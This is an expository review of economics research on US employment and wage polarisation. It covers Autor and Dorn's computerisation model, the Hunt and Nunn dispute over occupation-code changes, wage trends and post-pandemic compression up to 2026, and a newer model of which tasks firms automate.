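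Autor and Dorn's model does not follow careers, so the service share grows in the same way whether a 50-year-old clerk becomes a cleaner or a 20-year-old takes a cleaning job when they would once have become a clerk. But who loses depends on whether routine work shrinks because workers leave it or because fewer young people enter it. The evidence on entry suggests that much of the loss fell on young people who never got the routine jobs that earlier generations had held.

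### Recessions and people who stopped working

As Cortes and colleagues note, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in 2012 that most of the decline in routine employment took place during recessions. The figures for the whole population are consistent with this. The share in routine jobs fell from 37.6 per cent in 1999 to 31.7 per cent in 2009, a decade with two recessions, and had barely changed by 2014, at 31.2 per cent. Jaimovich and Siu linked these losses to "jobless recoveries", in which output grows again after a recession but employment does not.

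A likely reason routine job losses bunch in recessions is that firms put off reorganising while business is good, then cut routine jobs when sales fall and do not restore them afterwards. Computers did not suddenly become cheaper in recessions, so their price does not explain the timing. Delayed reorganisation would also fit the evidence on entry, because young people looking for their first job suffer most when firms stop hiring.

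To study the rise in non-employment, Cortes and colleagues added a choice about whether to work to a more general version of Autor and Dorn's model. When automation lowers the pay for routine skill, some people stop working and others move into manual jobs. As more people stop working, routine labour becomes scarcer, which supports its pay and leaves fewer of the remaining workers with a reason to move. Automation can therefore explain a large move into manual jobs or a large rise in non-employment, but not easily both.

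With realistic numbers, they found that automation on its own accounted for a relatively small part of the combined fall in routine work and rise in manual work and non-employment. They had assumed that computers could replace routine workers perfectly, which should have made the effect of automation as large as possible. The estimate depends on how strongly pay affects people's decisions about whether to work, a figure taken from studies of a tax credit for low-paid workers. It also holds education and government policy fixed, so it leaves out any effect automation had through changes in either.

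## 2011 to 2022: did low-wage employment grow, or did the occupation codes change?

To follow low-paid work over several decades, economists have to count the people in each occupation, and the US Census Bureau rewrites its list of occupations every ten years. If the Bureau files the same worker under stockroom work in one census and under cleaning in the next, the number of cleaners rises although nobody has changed jobs. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, argued that a change of this kind produced the apparent growth of low-wage employment before 2002. They published a later version in 2022 as *Has U.S. employment really polarized?*

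### How new codes can create apparent growth

The Bureau revises its list because some occupations disappear, new ones appear, and others come to need more skill. Equitable Growth's *New data on the changing U.S. occupational structure* describes the 2000 list as vastly different from the categories of the 1960s. In 2000 the Bureau also changed how it groups jobs, giving more weight to the type of work people do and less to their skill or education.

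Economists match each old occupation code to a new one using a table called a crosswalk. This works well for occupations that have only changed name or number, but badly for those the Bureau has split in two, because the old records don't show which of the two new occupations each worker would have been in.

In an invented economy of 1,000 workers, 100 are stockroom workers and 50 are cleaners. Twenty of the stockroom workers spend most of their day cleaning and are classified as cleaners under the new occupation codes. The next census therefore finds 80 stockroom workers and 70 cleaners, although everyone is doing the same work as before. A crosswalk that matches occupations by job title alone shows cleaners growing from 5 to 7 per cent of employment while the better-paid stockroom occupation shrinks.

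One remedy is to merge the two occupations, which gives 150 workers in both years. This removes the false growth but would also hide any real move from stockrooms into cleaning. Another is to code a sample of workers under both lists. If a fifth of the stockroom workers turn out to belong with the cleaners, the old count can be corrected to match. This works only if the proportion was also a fifth in earlier years.

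Foote, Ryan and Curtis (2015), in *Data Appendix for “Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle”*, found breaks in the government's employment figures in 1971 and 1983, when the 1970 and 1980 codes came into use. They forecast employment in four broad groups of occupations from past trends and treated the gap between the forecast and the published figure as the effect of the new codes. They then shifted all later figures by the same percentage.

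In 1971 the correction removed a sudden rise in low-skill manual employment. In 1983 it lowered the estimate of low-skill employment and raised that of routine manual employment, as one would expect if the new codes had moved some routine workers into the low-skill group. Low-skill employment also became more seasonal in 1983, which suggests that the group now contained different workers. The method also removes any real change that happened in the same quarter, but its results give some reason to suspect that new codes can inflate the count of low-skill jobs.

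### The 1980s and 1990s with consistent codes

Alexandru Lefter and Benjamin Sand published the first major challenge, *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, in 2011. They reproduced the accepted finding that jobs polarised in the 1990s but not in the 1980s. But when they made the occupation codes consistent in two other ways, they found that shifts in employment between occupations had been very similar in the two decades.

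Lefter and Sand built a further crosswalk covering 1970 to 2002 and found a long-term trend towards high-skill jobs and away from some middle-skill jobs, again without a sharp difference between the 1980s and the 1990s. They also found that growth in low-skill jobs depended heavily on the skill ranking used, whereas Autor and Dorn had reported in 2010 that different rankings gave very similar curves.

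Autor and Dorn replied that this criticism did not apply to their data, because they used consistent codes that Dorn had built in 2009 to correct such flaws. But Hunt and Nunn used the same codes and found that they still left large jumps in employment for many occupations when the 1980 and 2000 lists were introduced.

Lefter and Sand's result weakens the 2006 account by Autor, Katz and Kearney more than it weakens the 2013 paper. The 2006 account relied on jobs and pay changing together from one decade to the next. If employment shifted in the same way in both decades, those shifts cannot explain why wages at the bottom fell behind in one and caught up in the other. Autor and Dorn dated the growth of service jobs from 1980, so two similar decades were less of a problem for them, though they still had to show that the growth was real.

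### Counting the same workers under both lists

From 2000 to 2002, the Current Population Survey coded each worker's occupation twice, under the 1990 list and the 2000 list. The workers are the same, so any difference between the two counts comes from the codes alone.

Hunt and Nunn used this overlap to test whether low-wage employment had grown. Nobody disputed that high-wage occupations had gained share and middle-wage ones had lost it. They took the lowest-paid occupations that together employed 10 per cent of workers in 1983 and followed their share of employment year by year. Their main series leaves out health and nursing aides, a large and fast-growing occupation on the edge of the bottom tenth, but they also ran the test with the aides included.

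In the unadjusted figures, the share of low-wage occupations jumps when the new codes begin. Hunt and Nunn removed the jump by making the old and new series equal in 2002. They also corrected for the new codes of 1983 and for the 1994 survey redesign, which moved workers into better-paid occupations. For those two breaks, they assumed the share changed at the average pace of the years on either side.

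After these corrections, the share of jobs in low-wage occupations shows no trend until about 2002, whether or not the aides are counted. It then rises until about 2012. *Don't Blame the Robots* had similarly reported that low-wage occupations made up less than 15 per cent of jobs, and that their share was fairly stable from the 1950s until it grew in the 2000s.

Hunt and Nunn then looked at the 1990s, the decade in which polarisation had seemed clearest. They drew the employment curve in four ways.

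| How they measured the change | Employment share of the lowest-paid occupations |
|---|---|
| 1989 to 1999, unadjusted | Falls |
| 1989 to 1999, adjusted for the 1994 redesign | Rises slightly |
| The same, extended to 2000 under the old codes | Rises slightly |
| The same, extended to 2000 under the new codes | Rises considerably |

The last curve resembles the one Autor published from census data. The census first used the new codes in 2000, so a comparison with 1990 includes the jump. The evidence is strong because the last two rows differ only in how the survey classified people in 2000.

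The test shows less clearly how much real growth remains. Hunt and Nunn did not use the improved crosswalk that Lefter and Sand had proposed, or another that Shim and Yang published in 2018. They shifted the series up or down at each break, which corrects its level but not its later growth. They noticed that the new codes also produced faster growth in low-wage employment between 2000 and 2002 but did not correct for it, so the rise they date from 2002 may partly reflect the new codes.

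Until 1989, the survey behind Hunt and Nunn's ranking of occupations left tips out of earnings, so waiters had the lowest hourly pay of any occupation. They ranked much higher afterwards. This seems to matter little, because the results hardly changed when Hunt and Nunn used Autor and Dorn's ranking instead.

Whether farm work is counted makes more difference. American studies of polarisation usually leave it out, but when Hunt and Nunn included it, they found that the share of low-wage occupations fell clearly up to 1999. Cerina, Moro and Rendall (2021), in *A Note on Employment and Wage Polarization in the U.S.*, found that leaving out farm occupations increased the measured polarisation of employment and produced wage polarisation that was absent when those occupations were included. Leaving them out is defensible when testing the effect of computers, because farm employment was shrinking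 long before computers were cheap, but a study that does so cannot show whether low-paid work as a whole became more common.

### How much of the growth in service jobs is in doubt

In Autor and Dorn's figures, service occupations gained 3.0 percentage points between 1980 and 2005. Only the 1.1-point rise in the 1990s compares counts made under very different codes, because the 1980 and 1990 lists are similar and the figures for 2000 and 2005 both come after the big change. Even if that whole rise came from the change in codes, roughly 1.9 points would remain.

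Hunt and Nunn's own results are consistent with some early growth. When they followed only the service occupations in the bottom tenth, the share rose in the early 1980s, then stayed flat until about 2001. When they widened the group to the lowest-paid fifth, to match Autor and Dorn's chart of service jobs by decade, they found a slight upward trend from 1973 to 1991. Autor and Dorn's trend was twice as steep, which Hunt and Nunn attributed to an unusually low starting figure for 1979.

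The two pairs of economists therefore disagree most about the 1990s, the decade when service pay rose most. If service employment was flat then, growing demand for services is a less likely reason for the rise in pay.

### Was 2002 too late for computers?

Hunt and Nunn concluded from their dates that computers could not have caused both polarisation and the rise in wage inequality. Computerisation, automation, offshoring and the rise in inequality all began well before 2002.

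They linked the growth of low-wage occupations after 2002 to a change in women's work. Before then, women were leaving these occupations while men were entering them, so the total stayed about the same. Women's movement into better-paid occupations then stalled while men kept arriving. This describes who took the jobs but doesn't explain why women stopped moving up, so technology could still have played a part.

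Computers could also have had a delayed effect, because the loss of routine office jobs was greatest after 2000. But accepting this explanation would mean abandoning much of the original theory, because low-wage job growth that began around 2002 cannot explain why wages had been growing more unequal since the 1980s.

It is also unclear whether employment grew at both ends of the pay scale after 2000. Hunt and Nunn found clear polarisation between 2000 and 2010, but in Autor's figures the best-paid occupations had stopped gaining share of employment.

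### Sorting people by their own pay

Hunt and Nunn also ran a test that needs no occupation codes. They divided workers into four groups by each worker's own hourly wage, setting the boundaries so that each group held a quarter of workers in 1979. They kept the boundaries fixed in real terms and counted the workers in each group every year up to 2018.

People tend to report round wages such as $10 or $15 an hour, so inflation could move a large group of workers across a wage boundary in one year. To prevent this, Hunt and Nunn added a small random amount to each wage.

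| Real hourly wage, in 2018 dollars | Share of workers, 1979 | Share of workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $11.71 | 25% | 18% |
| $11.71 to $25.25 (two groups) | 50% | 47% |
| Over $25.25 | 25% | 35% |

The middle and bottom groups both shrank, the bottom by more. The bottom group had grown to 30 per cent in the mid-1980s before it declined. Over the long run the top grew and the bottom shrank, whereas under polarisation both would grow.

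The averages combine very different trends for women and men. Women moved into higher wage groups until about 2003, after which the share of women in the bottom group rose until 2012. Men moved into lower groups in the 1980s, partly recovered between 1992 and 2003, and moved little after that. Hunt and Nunn estimated that changes in the mix of occupations reduced the share of women in the bottom group until 2001 and had almost no effect on the share of men there.

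Because the boundaries are fixed, this tests whether people became better paid, not whether the middle declined relative to the top and bottom. If every wage rose by a fifth in real terms, the bottom group would shrink and the top group would grow, even though relative wages had not changed. Rising age and education had a similar effect. Hunt and Nunn calculated that if both had stayed at their 1979 levels, the bottom group would have grown considerably and the two upper groups would have shrunk, so the top and bottom would still not have grown together.

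To remove the effect of general wage growth, they compared each wage's distance from the median in 1973 and in 2018. Wages above the median had moved much further from it, while those below had barely moved relative to it, so almost all the increase in spread was in the upper half.

### Pay within occupations

Low-wage occupations can grow while low-wage work declines, if pay within those occupations rises. In the early 1970s almost 70 per cent of workers in the lowest-paid occupations belonged to the bottom wage group, but by 2018 only half did.

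An occupation's average wage is a poor guide to what any one worker in it earns. Hunt and Nunn found that in 1983 only three of 330 occupations had average pay at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages. Workers between the 40th and 50th percentiles of individual pay, a tenth of the workforce, were spread across the whole skill ranking and made up no more than 17 per cent of any of its 100 percentiles, even those in the middle.

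Economists can divide the variance of log wages, a common measure of inequality, into two parts:

total variance = variance of occupations' average pay + average variance of pay within occupations

Both terms weight each occupation by its employment. The second term would be zero if all cooks earned one wage and all accountants another. Hunt and Nunn found that this term accounted for 86 per cent of the increase in variance from 1973 to 2018, as pay became more unequal among people in the same detailed occupation.

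The remaining 14 per cent comes from changes in the average pay of occupations and in the number of people at each level. This split slightly understates the effect the job mix can have, because pay varies more in some occupations than in others. If more people become managers, whose pay may range widely, the within-occupation part rises even if no manager's pay changes. But *Don’t Blame the Robots* used a different method and also found that the job mix had a small effect in most periods.

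The 86 per cent figure does not rule out computers as a cause of rising inequality. Automation might raise the pay of an accounting clerk who handles difficult cases and lower that of one who enters figures, and the resulting inequality would lie entirely within one occupation. Hunt and Nunn accepted that computers might be increasing inequality, but argued that one cannot tell by comparing occupations. In a 2019 article reproduced by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they suggested that the rise in inequality had several causes, ranging from changes in labour market institutions to globalisation.

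### A rising share, or one that falls less than the middle

The dispute is partly about what counts as polarisation. Hunt and Nunn required low-wage occupations' share of employment to rise. Other economists require only that it rise relative to the share of middle-wage occupations. If low-wage occupations stay at 10 per cent of employment while middle-wage occupations fall from 60 to 50 per cent, employment has polarised only under the second definition.

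This difference explains why economists disagreed about the same curve. In Autor's figures for 1979 to 1989, employment fell in almost all low-paid occupations, but it fell most around the 20th skill percentile and less at the very bottom. Autor called this polarisation, while Hunt and Nunn interpreted it as workers moving into higher-paid occupations.

On the looser definition, Hunt and Nunn's adjusted series shows polarisation before 2002, since low-wage employment was flat while middle-wage employment declined. Flat low-wage employment also counts against the older theory that technology simply favours skill. Autor and Dorn's model requires more than flat low-wage employment, because workers who leave routine jobs must move into services and increase the service share of employment.

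But the model holds the number of low-skill workers constant, while their share of the workforce was falling. Autor pointed out in 2019 that noncollege workers, considered on their own, had moved towards low-wage occupations. Hunt and Nunn, who unlike Autor and Dorn counted people with some college as noncollege, agreed. They accepted that computers might have been pushing less educated people into low-wage work while rising education pulled others out of it, leaving the total flat.

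This concession matters because Autor and Dorn's main test used the share of noncollege workers' hours in service jobs. It does not confirm their theory, though, because that share also rises when the noncollege group shrinks. Noncollege workers in low-wage occupations declined as a share of total employment throughout 1973–2018.

Hunt and Nunn thought no one could convincingly calculate what would have happened if education had not risen, though that would be the natural check. The calculation would require assuming that people who gain a degree leave low-wage occupations at the rate implied by today's gap between graduates and others. That gap partly reflects who chooses to go to college, and it might narrow if many more people had degrees.

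### Can a change of codes bias the comparison between zones?

If new codes raised the measured service share by one percentage point in every commuting zone, the differences between zones would stay the same. An error that varied at random between zones would make Autor and Dorn's estimate less precise but would not bias it. The codes could bias the comparison only if they wrongly counted more people as service workers in zones that had started with more routine work.

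New codes might have moved some routine workers into service occupations, as Foote and colleagues suspected of the 1983 change, but the error would have to be very large to explain Autor and Dorn's result. The routine share was about 33 per cent nationally and differed by 7.1 points between zones at the 20th and 80th percentiles. If the entire 6.9-point national rise in noncollege workers' service share had been misclassified routine workers, spread across zones in proportion to their routine shares, false growth would have differed between those zones by about 1.5 points (6.9 × 7.1 ÷ 33). That is less than the 2.4 points implied by Autor and Dorn's coefficient. A larger bias would require the misclassified occupations to be unusually concentrated in the most routine-intensive zones.

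The timing also supports Autor and Dorn's findings. The routine share predicted growth in service jobs in the 1980s and, most strongly, from 2000 to 2005, and neither period spans the 2000 change in occupation codes. Their result for 1950 to 1970 is less secure, because the 1970 list was the most thorough revision since 1940. The change in codes could therefore partly explain why service jobs grew more slowly in high-routine zones before computers.

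The change of occupation codes could distort two other results more than the one on service jobs. If the new codes moved people out of routine occupations, zones with many such workers would appear to lose the most routine work, which is what Autor and Dorn found. Their wage test compares 1980 directly with 2005, so it spans the change of codes. If the 2000 list brought somewhat better-paid workers into service occupations, service pay would appear to rise, and to rise most where those workers were common. The estimated difference in service pay between high- and low-routine zones was only about 3 log points, so even a modest reclassification could matter.

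## From 2005 to 2026: how the pattern of jobs and wages changed

Autor and Dorn's data stop in 2005, when low-paid service jobs were growing faster than at any time since 1980. If cheaper computers caused that growth, it should have continued, because computers kept getting cheaper and millions of people still did routine work. Later job counts can test this, and changes in occupation codes affect them less because a comparison that starts in 2000 avoids the largest change.

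### Low-paid service jobs stop growing

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, divided occupations into low-, middle- and high-paid groups and tracked each group's share of employment. They found strong polarisation from 2000 to 2010 and weaker polarisation from then until 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the low-paid and middle-paid groups' shares each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the high-paid group's share rose by slightly more than 4.

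Service occupations stopped increasing their share of employment in the early 2010s, years before the pandemic. The pandemic explains some of the more recent losses in low-wage jobs. It sharply cut employment in food service and personal care in 2020, and these jobs had only partly recovered by 2024. Apart from health support, which includes home health aides, service occupations employed about the same share of workers in 2024 as 20 years earlier.

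Hunt and Nunn, using a different survey, dated the growth of low-wage occupations to about 2002–2012. The period in which both sets of figures show low-paid jobs gaining share therefore lasts only about a decade, and Autor and Dorn's data end partway through it.

Deming and colleagues suggest that service jobs stopped growing because low-paid labour became scarcer and more expensive, but the timing fits only the later years. EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports that real pay at the 10th percentile fell by about 2 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Labour was not yet getting more expensive when service jobs stopped growing, so weak demand for services is a more likely initial cause.

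### Offices, factories and shops

Routine office work declined faster than before. The share of jobs in office and administrative support fell by 12 per cent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 per cent in the following decade. The blue-collar share of employment had fallen by about 4 percentage points a decade since 1960, but it levelled off at roughly a fifth after 2010.

The middle of the job market had never shrunk evenly. In *Is the Middle of the U.S. Job Market Really Disappearing?*, Holzer reported that the share of jobs needing some training after high school but no four-year degree fell from 55 per cent in 1986 to 48 per cent in 2006. Clerical, production and transport jobs accounted for almost all of the decline, while technicians and repair workers held or increased their share. Holzer used these figures to criticise the polarisation story, but they fit the idea that computers replace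 routine work, since clerks and production workers do more routine work than technicians do.

Retail sales jobs fit Autor and Dorn's account less well. They made up about 7.5 per cent of employment from 2003 to 2013 and 5.7 per cent in 2023. Deming and colleagues attribute the fall to online shopping, which also created jobs for delivery drivers and warehouse staff. Online shopping can replace shop assistants without doing what they do with each customer, because the customer no longer comes to the shop, so a score for how routine an assistant's tasks are would not predict this kind of loss.

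The levelling-off of factory work is relevant to Bárány and Siegel's theory that fast productivity growth in manufacturing pushes workers into services at both ends of the pay scale. Deming and colleagues report that manufacturing productivity outpaced the rest of the economy from 1970 to the early 2000s but has not done so since 2010, so the theory correctly implies that this source of polarisation should have faded. But manufacturing productivity did not outpace the rest of the economy in the 1950s and 1960s either, though Bárány and Siegel date polarisation from the 1950s.

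To see how unusual the computer era was, Deming and colleagues added up the changes in employment share of about 20 broad occupation groups over each decade, counting gains and losses alike. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, so together they add 3.1 percentage points to that decade's total. On this measure, the job mix changed most between 1940 and 1970 and least between 1990 and 2017. Polarisation was a modest shift compared with the move out of farming, although this measure misses changes within the broad groups.

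### The recovery of technical jobs

Beaudry, Green and Sand argued that demand for cognitive work fell after 2000 because firms had finished building their computer systems. Employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics did shrink in the 2000s, but its share of all jobs rose from 6.5 per cent in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024. Computer occupations accounted for about 60 per cent of the increase.

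Investment in software and information equipment followed a similar path. It peaked at nearly 4.5 per cent of GDP in 2000, fell steeply and has since recovered to above 4 per cent. The two series are consistent with the idea that demand for analysts and programmers depends on how much firms invest in computing. They also suggest that the fall in demand was temporary, at least for technical work.

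Deming and colleagues found large gains for high-paid jobs between 2000 and 2010, whereas in Autor's figures the best-paid fifth of occupations gained nothing between 1999 and 2007. Two differences in method could explain the gap. Deming and colleagues' period includes a deep recession, and recessions hit routine, middle-paid jobs hardest. Their high-paid group is also much broader than the top fifth, and includes managerial, teaching and healthcare jobs that kept growing while technical jobs shrank.

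### Workers without degrees in cities

In a 2019 lecture, Autor showed that the loss of middle-paid jobs had been worst in large cities. These cities once offered people without a four-year degree many clerical and factory jobs that paid better than work elsewhere. As those jobs disappeared, these workers moved towards low-paid jobs that need little training, and the extra pay they had earned for living in a city shrank.

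In a follow-up, Autor (2020) found that this urban premium had weakened or disappeared, with large differences by race. It rose slightly for white workers without a four-year degree, but fell by 5 to 7 percentage points for Latino workers and by 12 to 16 points for Black workers, according to Route Fifty's *Job Prospects In Cities Dim For Workers Without College Degrees, Study Finds* (2020). Black men were also the only group of urban graduates whose relative wages fell between 1980 and 2015. Autor attributed this to the Black middle class having relied more than others on skilled blue-collar, clerical and government jobs.

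These findings are compatible with the 2013 result that service pay rose most in places with many routine jobs, which included New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Suppose routine jobs pay $20 an hour and service jobs $12 everywhere. Among workers without degrees, half in a city and a quarter elsewhere have routine jobs, and the rest have service jobs. They earn $16 on average in the city and $14 elsewhere, a premium of 14 per cent. If the city's share of routine jobs then falls to a quarter and its service pay rises to $12.50, the average there drops to about $14.40 and the premium to 3 per cent. Service workers in the city have had a raise that those elsewhere did not get, but a person without a degree now gains much less on average from moving there.

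Autor and Dorn found that routine-intensive zones attracted workers with very little education as well as graduates. By 2020, Autor was writing that workers without degrees were avoiding thriving cities. Most economists blame housing costs. Autor accepts that explanation but considers it incomplete, because these workers had also lost the higher pay they used to earn in those cities.

### Pay at the bottom catches up

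The table shows growth in real hourly pay since 2005, calculated from the yearly figures that EPI publishes.

| Period | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2014 | +1.4% | −0.2% | +6.5% |
| 2014–2019 | +12.9% | +9.6% | +11.5% |
| 2019–2025 | +15.0% | +6.6% | +7.4% |

Low-paid workers' pay barely rose in the first period, which includes the strongest growth in service jobs. It rose sharply only after those jobs had stopped growing. The 50/10 gap was about 19 log points wider in 1988 than in 1979, but by 2025 it was only about 1 point wider than in 1979. The 90/50 gap was still about 23 points wider.

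*The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) examined the fastest part of this change. Between 2019 and mid-2023, the log wage gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles fell by 8.6 points, after rising by 28.6 points over the previous 40 years. Nearly three quarters of the fall came from the lower half of the distribution. The word "unexpected" refers partly to Autor's own forecast in 2020 that the pandemic would leave noncollege workers with stagnant wages.

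They also compared occupations, as Autor and Dorn had done. From early 2020 to mid-2023, pay in the lowest-paid third of occupations grew by 4 percentage points more than in the middle third and 10 points more than in the top third. Pay rose least at the top, where it had risen most between 1980 and 2005.

### Minimum wages before 2020, competition for workers afterwards

Minimum wages explain much of the improvement before the pandemic. From 2015 to 2019, the 50/10 gap narrowed only in states with minimum wages above the federal level. When Autor and colleagues compared states, each 1 log point rise in the minimum wage went with a rise of 0.41 log points in pay at the 10th percentile. For 2020 to 2023, the corresponding rise was only 0.13 log points. The gap also narrowed slightly more in states that had kept the federal minimum during those years.

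The later gains were larger where employers had more trouble finding and keeping staff. Autor and colleagues measured how tight each state's labour market was by combining its unemployment rate with the rate at which people moved straight from one job to another. From 2015 to 2023, wages grew about 2.6 percentage points a year faster in labour markets that were one standard deviation tighter, although the margin of error is wide.

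A tight market can raise low pay through competition between employers. In the model that Autor and colleagues used, the share of a firm's workers who leave each month for better-paid jobs is

λ × (1 − F)

where λ is the chance that a worker receives an outside offer and F is the share of offers that pay less than the worker's present wage. If λ is 2 per cent, a firm that pays more than only a tenth of offers loses 1.8 per cent of its staff each month, and one that pays more than nine tenths loses 0.2 per cent. When λ doubles, the first firm loses 3.6 per cent and the second 0.4. The low-paying firm has to raise wages or shrink.

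The evidence matches this account well. Among noncollege workers under 40, the share changing employers each month rose from 3.2 per cent before the pandemic to 4.0 per cent in 2021. The wage gains that narrowed the distribution went to people who changed jobs. Inequality also fell mainly among people of the same age and education, as would be expected if some had earned less simply because their employers paid worse.

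Autor and colleagues could not say for certain why workers became more willing to change jobs. Possible reasons are that mass layoffs had broken many people's ties to their old employers and that government payments had given poor households enough savings to look for other work. Noncollege employment had returned to its early-2020 level by mid-2022, so a lasting withdrawal of these workers from the labour force is not the explanation.

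### Whether the gains lasted

In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube found, using data to November 2025, that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative gains. Adjusting for age, education and sex made the gains look larger, but they had stopped growing. In 2025 real pay fell by 0.3 per cent at the 10th percentile and rose by 0.8 per cent at the median, according to EPI. Unemployment was rising, and gains that depend on competition for workers should stall when that happens.

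The slowdown may have started earlier. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, found that weekly earnings of the lowest-paid tenth had grown more slowly than the median since 2023. Weekly earnings can change differently from hourly pay because they also depend on hours worked. The Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026) divides workers into four groups by pay and follows the median in each. Real wage growth turned negative for the lowest-paid group in late 2024 and for the other three by early 2026.

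Low-paid workers also gained less in money than high-paid workers, although their pay rose by a larger percentage. The Cleveland Fed's *Dollars and Cents* (2026) reports that real hourly pay rose by 9.7 per cent at the 10th percentile and 4.5 per cent at the 90th from 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. Those rises were worth $1.34 and $3.09 an hour respectively.

### The college premium stops rising

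At the top of the scale, the long rise in graduates' relative pay (the college premium) ended. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) updated the supply-and-demand model that he and Murphy fitted in 1992. He finds that wage inequality rose until about 2015 and has narrowed modestly since, while the college premium has been flat since 2015. Others date the flattening earlier. *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* finds no growth between 2010 and 2015, and the economist Leila Bengali told the Minneapolis Fed that the premium had been flat since 2000.

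Katz estimates that rising returns to education explain 75 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent of the growth between 2000 and 2023. His model also predicts a higher wage premium in the 2020s than graduates earn. He lists tight labour markets and inflation among the possible reasons.

Employers may also be rewarding graduates partly through remote work rather than wages, which would explain some of the apparent narrowing of the pay gap between graduates and other workers. About 40 per cent of college workers still work remotely, compared with under 10 per cent of high school workers. Autor and colleagues cite surveys in which working from home is valued at about 8 per cent of pay. Averaged over all graduates, the benefit is worth roughly 3 per cent of pay, which wage data leave out.

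### How much of this the 2013 model can produce

The loss of office jobs continued, as the model predicts. The model also allows the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid work to stop growing, but only once nearly all low-skill workers are in services. Service jobs accounted for a fifth of noncollege workers' hours in 2005, so the economy was far from that point when the share of service jobs stalled.

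A slower fall in computer prices would slow the movement into services, but it would not stop it while office jobs were disappearing faster than before. Rising education could better reconcile the model with the facts. It can hold down low-paid work's share of all employment while noncollege workers are still moving into that work, as Hunt and Nunn accepted for the years before 2002. Deming and colleagues counted all workers together, so their figures do not rule this out. Having fewer noncollege workers would also raise service pay.

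Education changes too slowly, however, to explain a jump in pay at the bottom within three years. The jump is hard to explain in any other way with the model, because if the number of low-skill workers is fixed, service employment has to rise whenever service pay rises relative to the pay for routine skill. After 2016, pay in the lowest-paid occupations rose relative to pay in the middle, but their share of employment fell.

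The recovery of low pay after 2015 resembles the second stage of the 2006 model by Autor, Katz and Kearney, but that stage requires routine work to have run out, and it had not. Both that model and the 2013 one also assume that everyone doing the same manual work with the same skill earns the same wage. Under that assumption a cook cannot earn more by moving to another restaurant, yet many low-paid workers got their raises after 2020 by changing employers. Autor's 2014 revision comes closer, since it made service pay depend on how many people were competing for the jobs. But it also leaves out differences between employers, and it treats the supply of displaced workers as the main threat to low-paid workers' wages. Those wages rose from 2021 to 2023 even though office work was still shrinking.

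## 2023 to 2026: why the middle was automated, and whether AI does the same

Autor and Dorn assumed that computers replace people in the middle of the pay scale and derived the rest of their theory from that. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) try to explain why this happens. They argue that firms automate the tasks where a machine saves the most money. Automation begins in the middle because the simplest tasks are done by people with low pay, and the most complex tasks are hard for machines to do. As machines get cheaper and more capable, automation can spread to both.

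### Where a machine saves money

Suppose a machine costs $20 an hour. It cleans and keeps books as fast as the people who do those jobs, but does a manager's work at a tenth of the speed.

| Task | Cost of an hour's work by a person | Cost of the same work by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | $10 | $20 |
| Bookkeeping | $25 | $20 |
| Management | $60 | $200 |

The firm automates only the bookkeeping, although the machine is just as good at cleaning. If the machine's price falls to $8 an hour, the firm automates cleaning too, but using the machine for management still costs $80. A minimum wage of $21 would also lead the firm to automate cleaning, even at the machine's original price.

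In the model, tasks lie on a scale from the simplest to the most complex, and workers lie on a scale of skill. Skilled workers' advantage over unskilled ones grows with complexity, so without machines the least skilled do the simplest tasks and the most skilled do the hardest. Acemoglu and Loebbing assume that capital's productivity relative to any given worker has at most one peak along the scale. The tasks that machines take over therefore form a single block. The block leaves out the simplest task if

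w / a < c / b

where w is the wage of the least skilled workers, a is how much of the simplest task one of them can do, c is the cost of a unit of capital, and b is how much of that task a unit of capital can do. A similar condition keeps machines out of the most complex task.

The model determines wages, so whether automation starts in the middle depends on what people and machines are good at. Machines' productivity relative to the least skilled workers must rise as tasks become more complex than the simplest one, and their productivity relative to the most skilled workers must fall near the most complex task. In the example, a cleaner would be slower at bookkeeping than a bookkeeper, and so slower than the machine.

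As capital gets cheaper, automation can spread down until it covers all the simple tasks, stay in the middle indefinitely, or spread up to the most complex work. The outcome depends on whether machines do better, relative to people, at the simplest or the most complex tasks. The theory therefore allows for losses at the bottom or among professionals, and only evidence about machines' abilities can show which to expect.

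### Low pay or ease of programming

The older explanation is that middle-paid tasks were automated because they were the easiest to program. Cleaning and management were harder to program because people can do more than they can put into rules, which Autor later called Polanyi's paradox.

Both explanations fit the inequality above. A machine can be too expensive for the simplest task because it does the task badly, as Autor argued, or because the people who do it earn so little. Separating the two explanations requires a change in low wages without a change in technology. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite a study of the end of the Bracero programme, when about half a million Mexican farmworkers were shut out of American agriculture and farms replaced their labour with capital.

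*Automation and Rent Dissipation*, another paper by Acemoglu, attributes 52 per cent of the growth in US income inequality from 1980 to 2016 to automation. According to MIT Economics' *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, about 10 of those percentage points came from firms replacing workers who earned a wage premium. Firms seem to consider what a worker costs, as well as what a machine can do, when deciding which jobs to automate.

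In the 1980s, though, jobs such as cleaning probably escaped automation more because they were hard to program than because they paid little. No computer of that time could have cleaned an office at a reasonable price, so cleaners would have been safe from automation even on much higher wages. Low pay matters more once a machine can do the work. Acemoglu and Loebbing call their account complementary to Autor's.

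### What happens to jobs and wages

When capital gets cheaper, automation spreads from tasks of middling complexity to simpler and more complex ones. Workers become concentrated in the simplest and most complex tasks, so employment polarises.

Wages also polarise, in that workers whose skills are closest to the automated tasks lose the most relative to everyone else. Displaced workers compete for tasks that need similar skills and push down pay there, with less effect on tasks that need more different skills. In this model, the least skilled gain relative to the middle because their skills are further from the automated tasks, though they can still fall behind the top. In Autor and Dorn's model, pay at the bottom depends instead on how readily consumers switch between goods and services.

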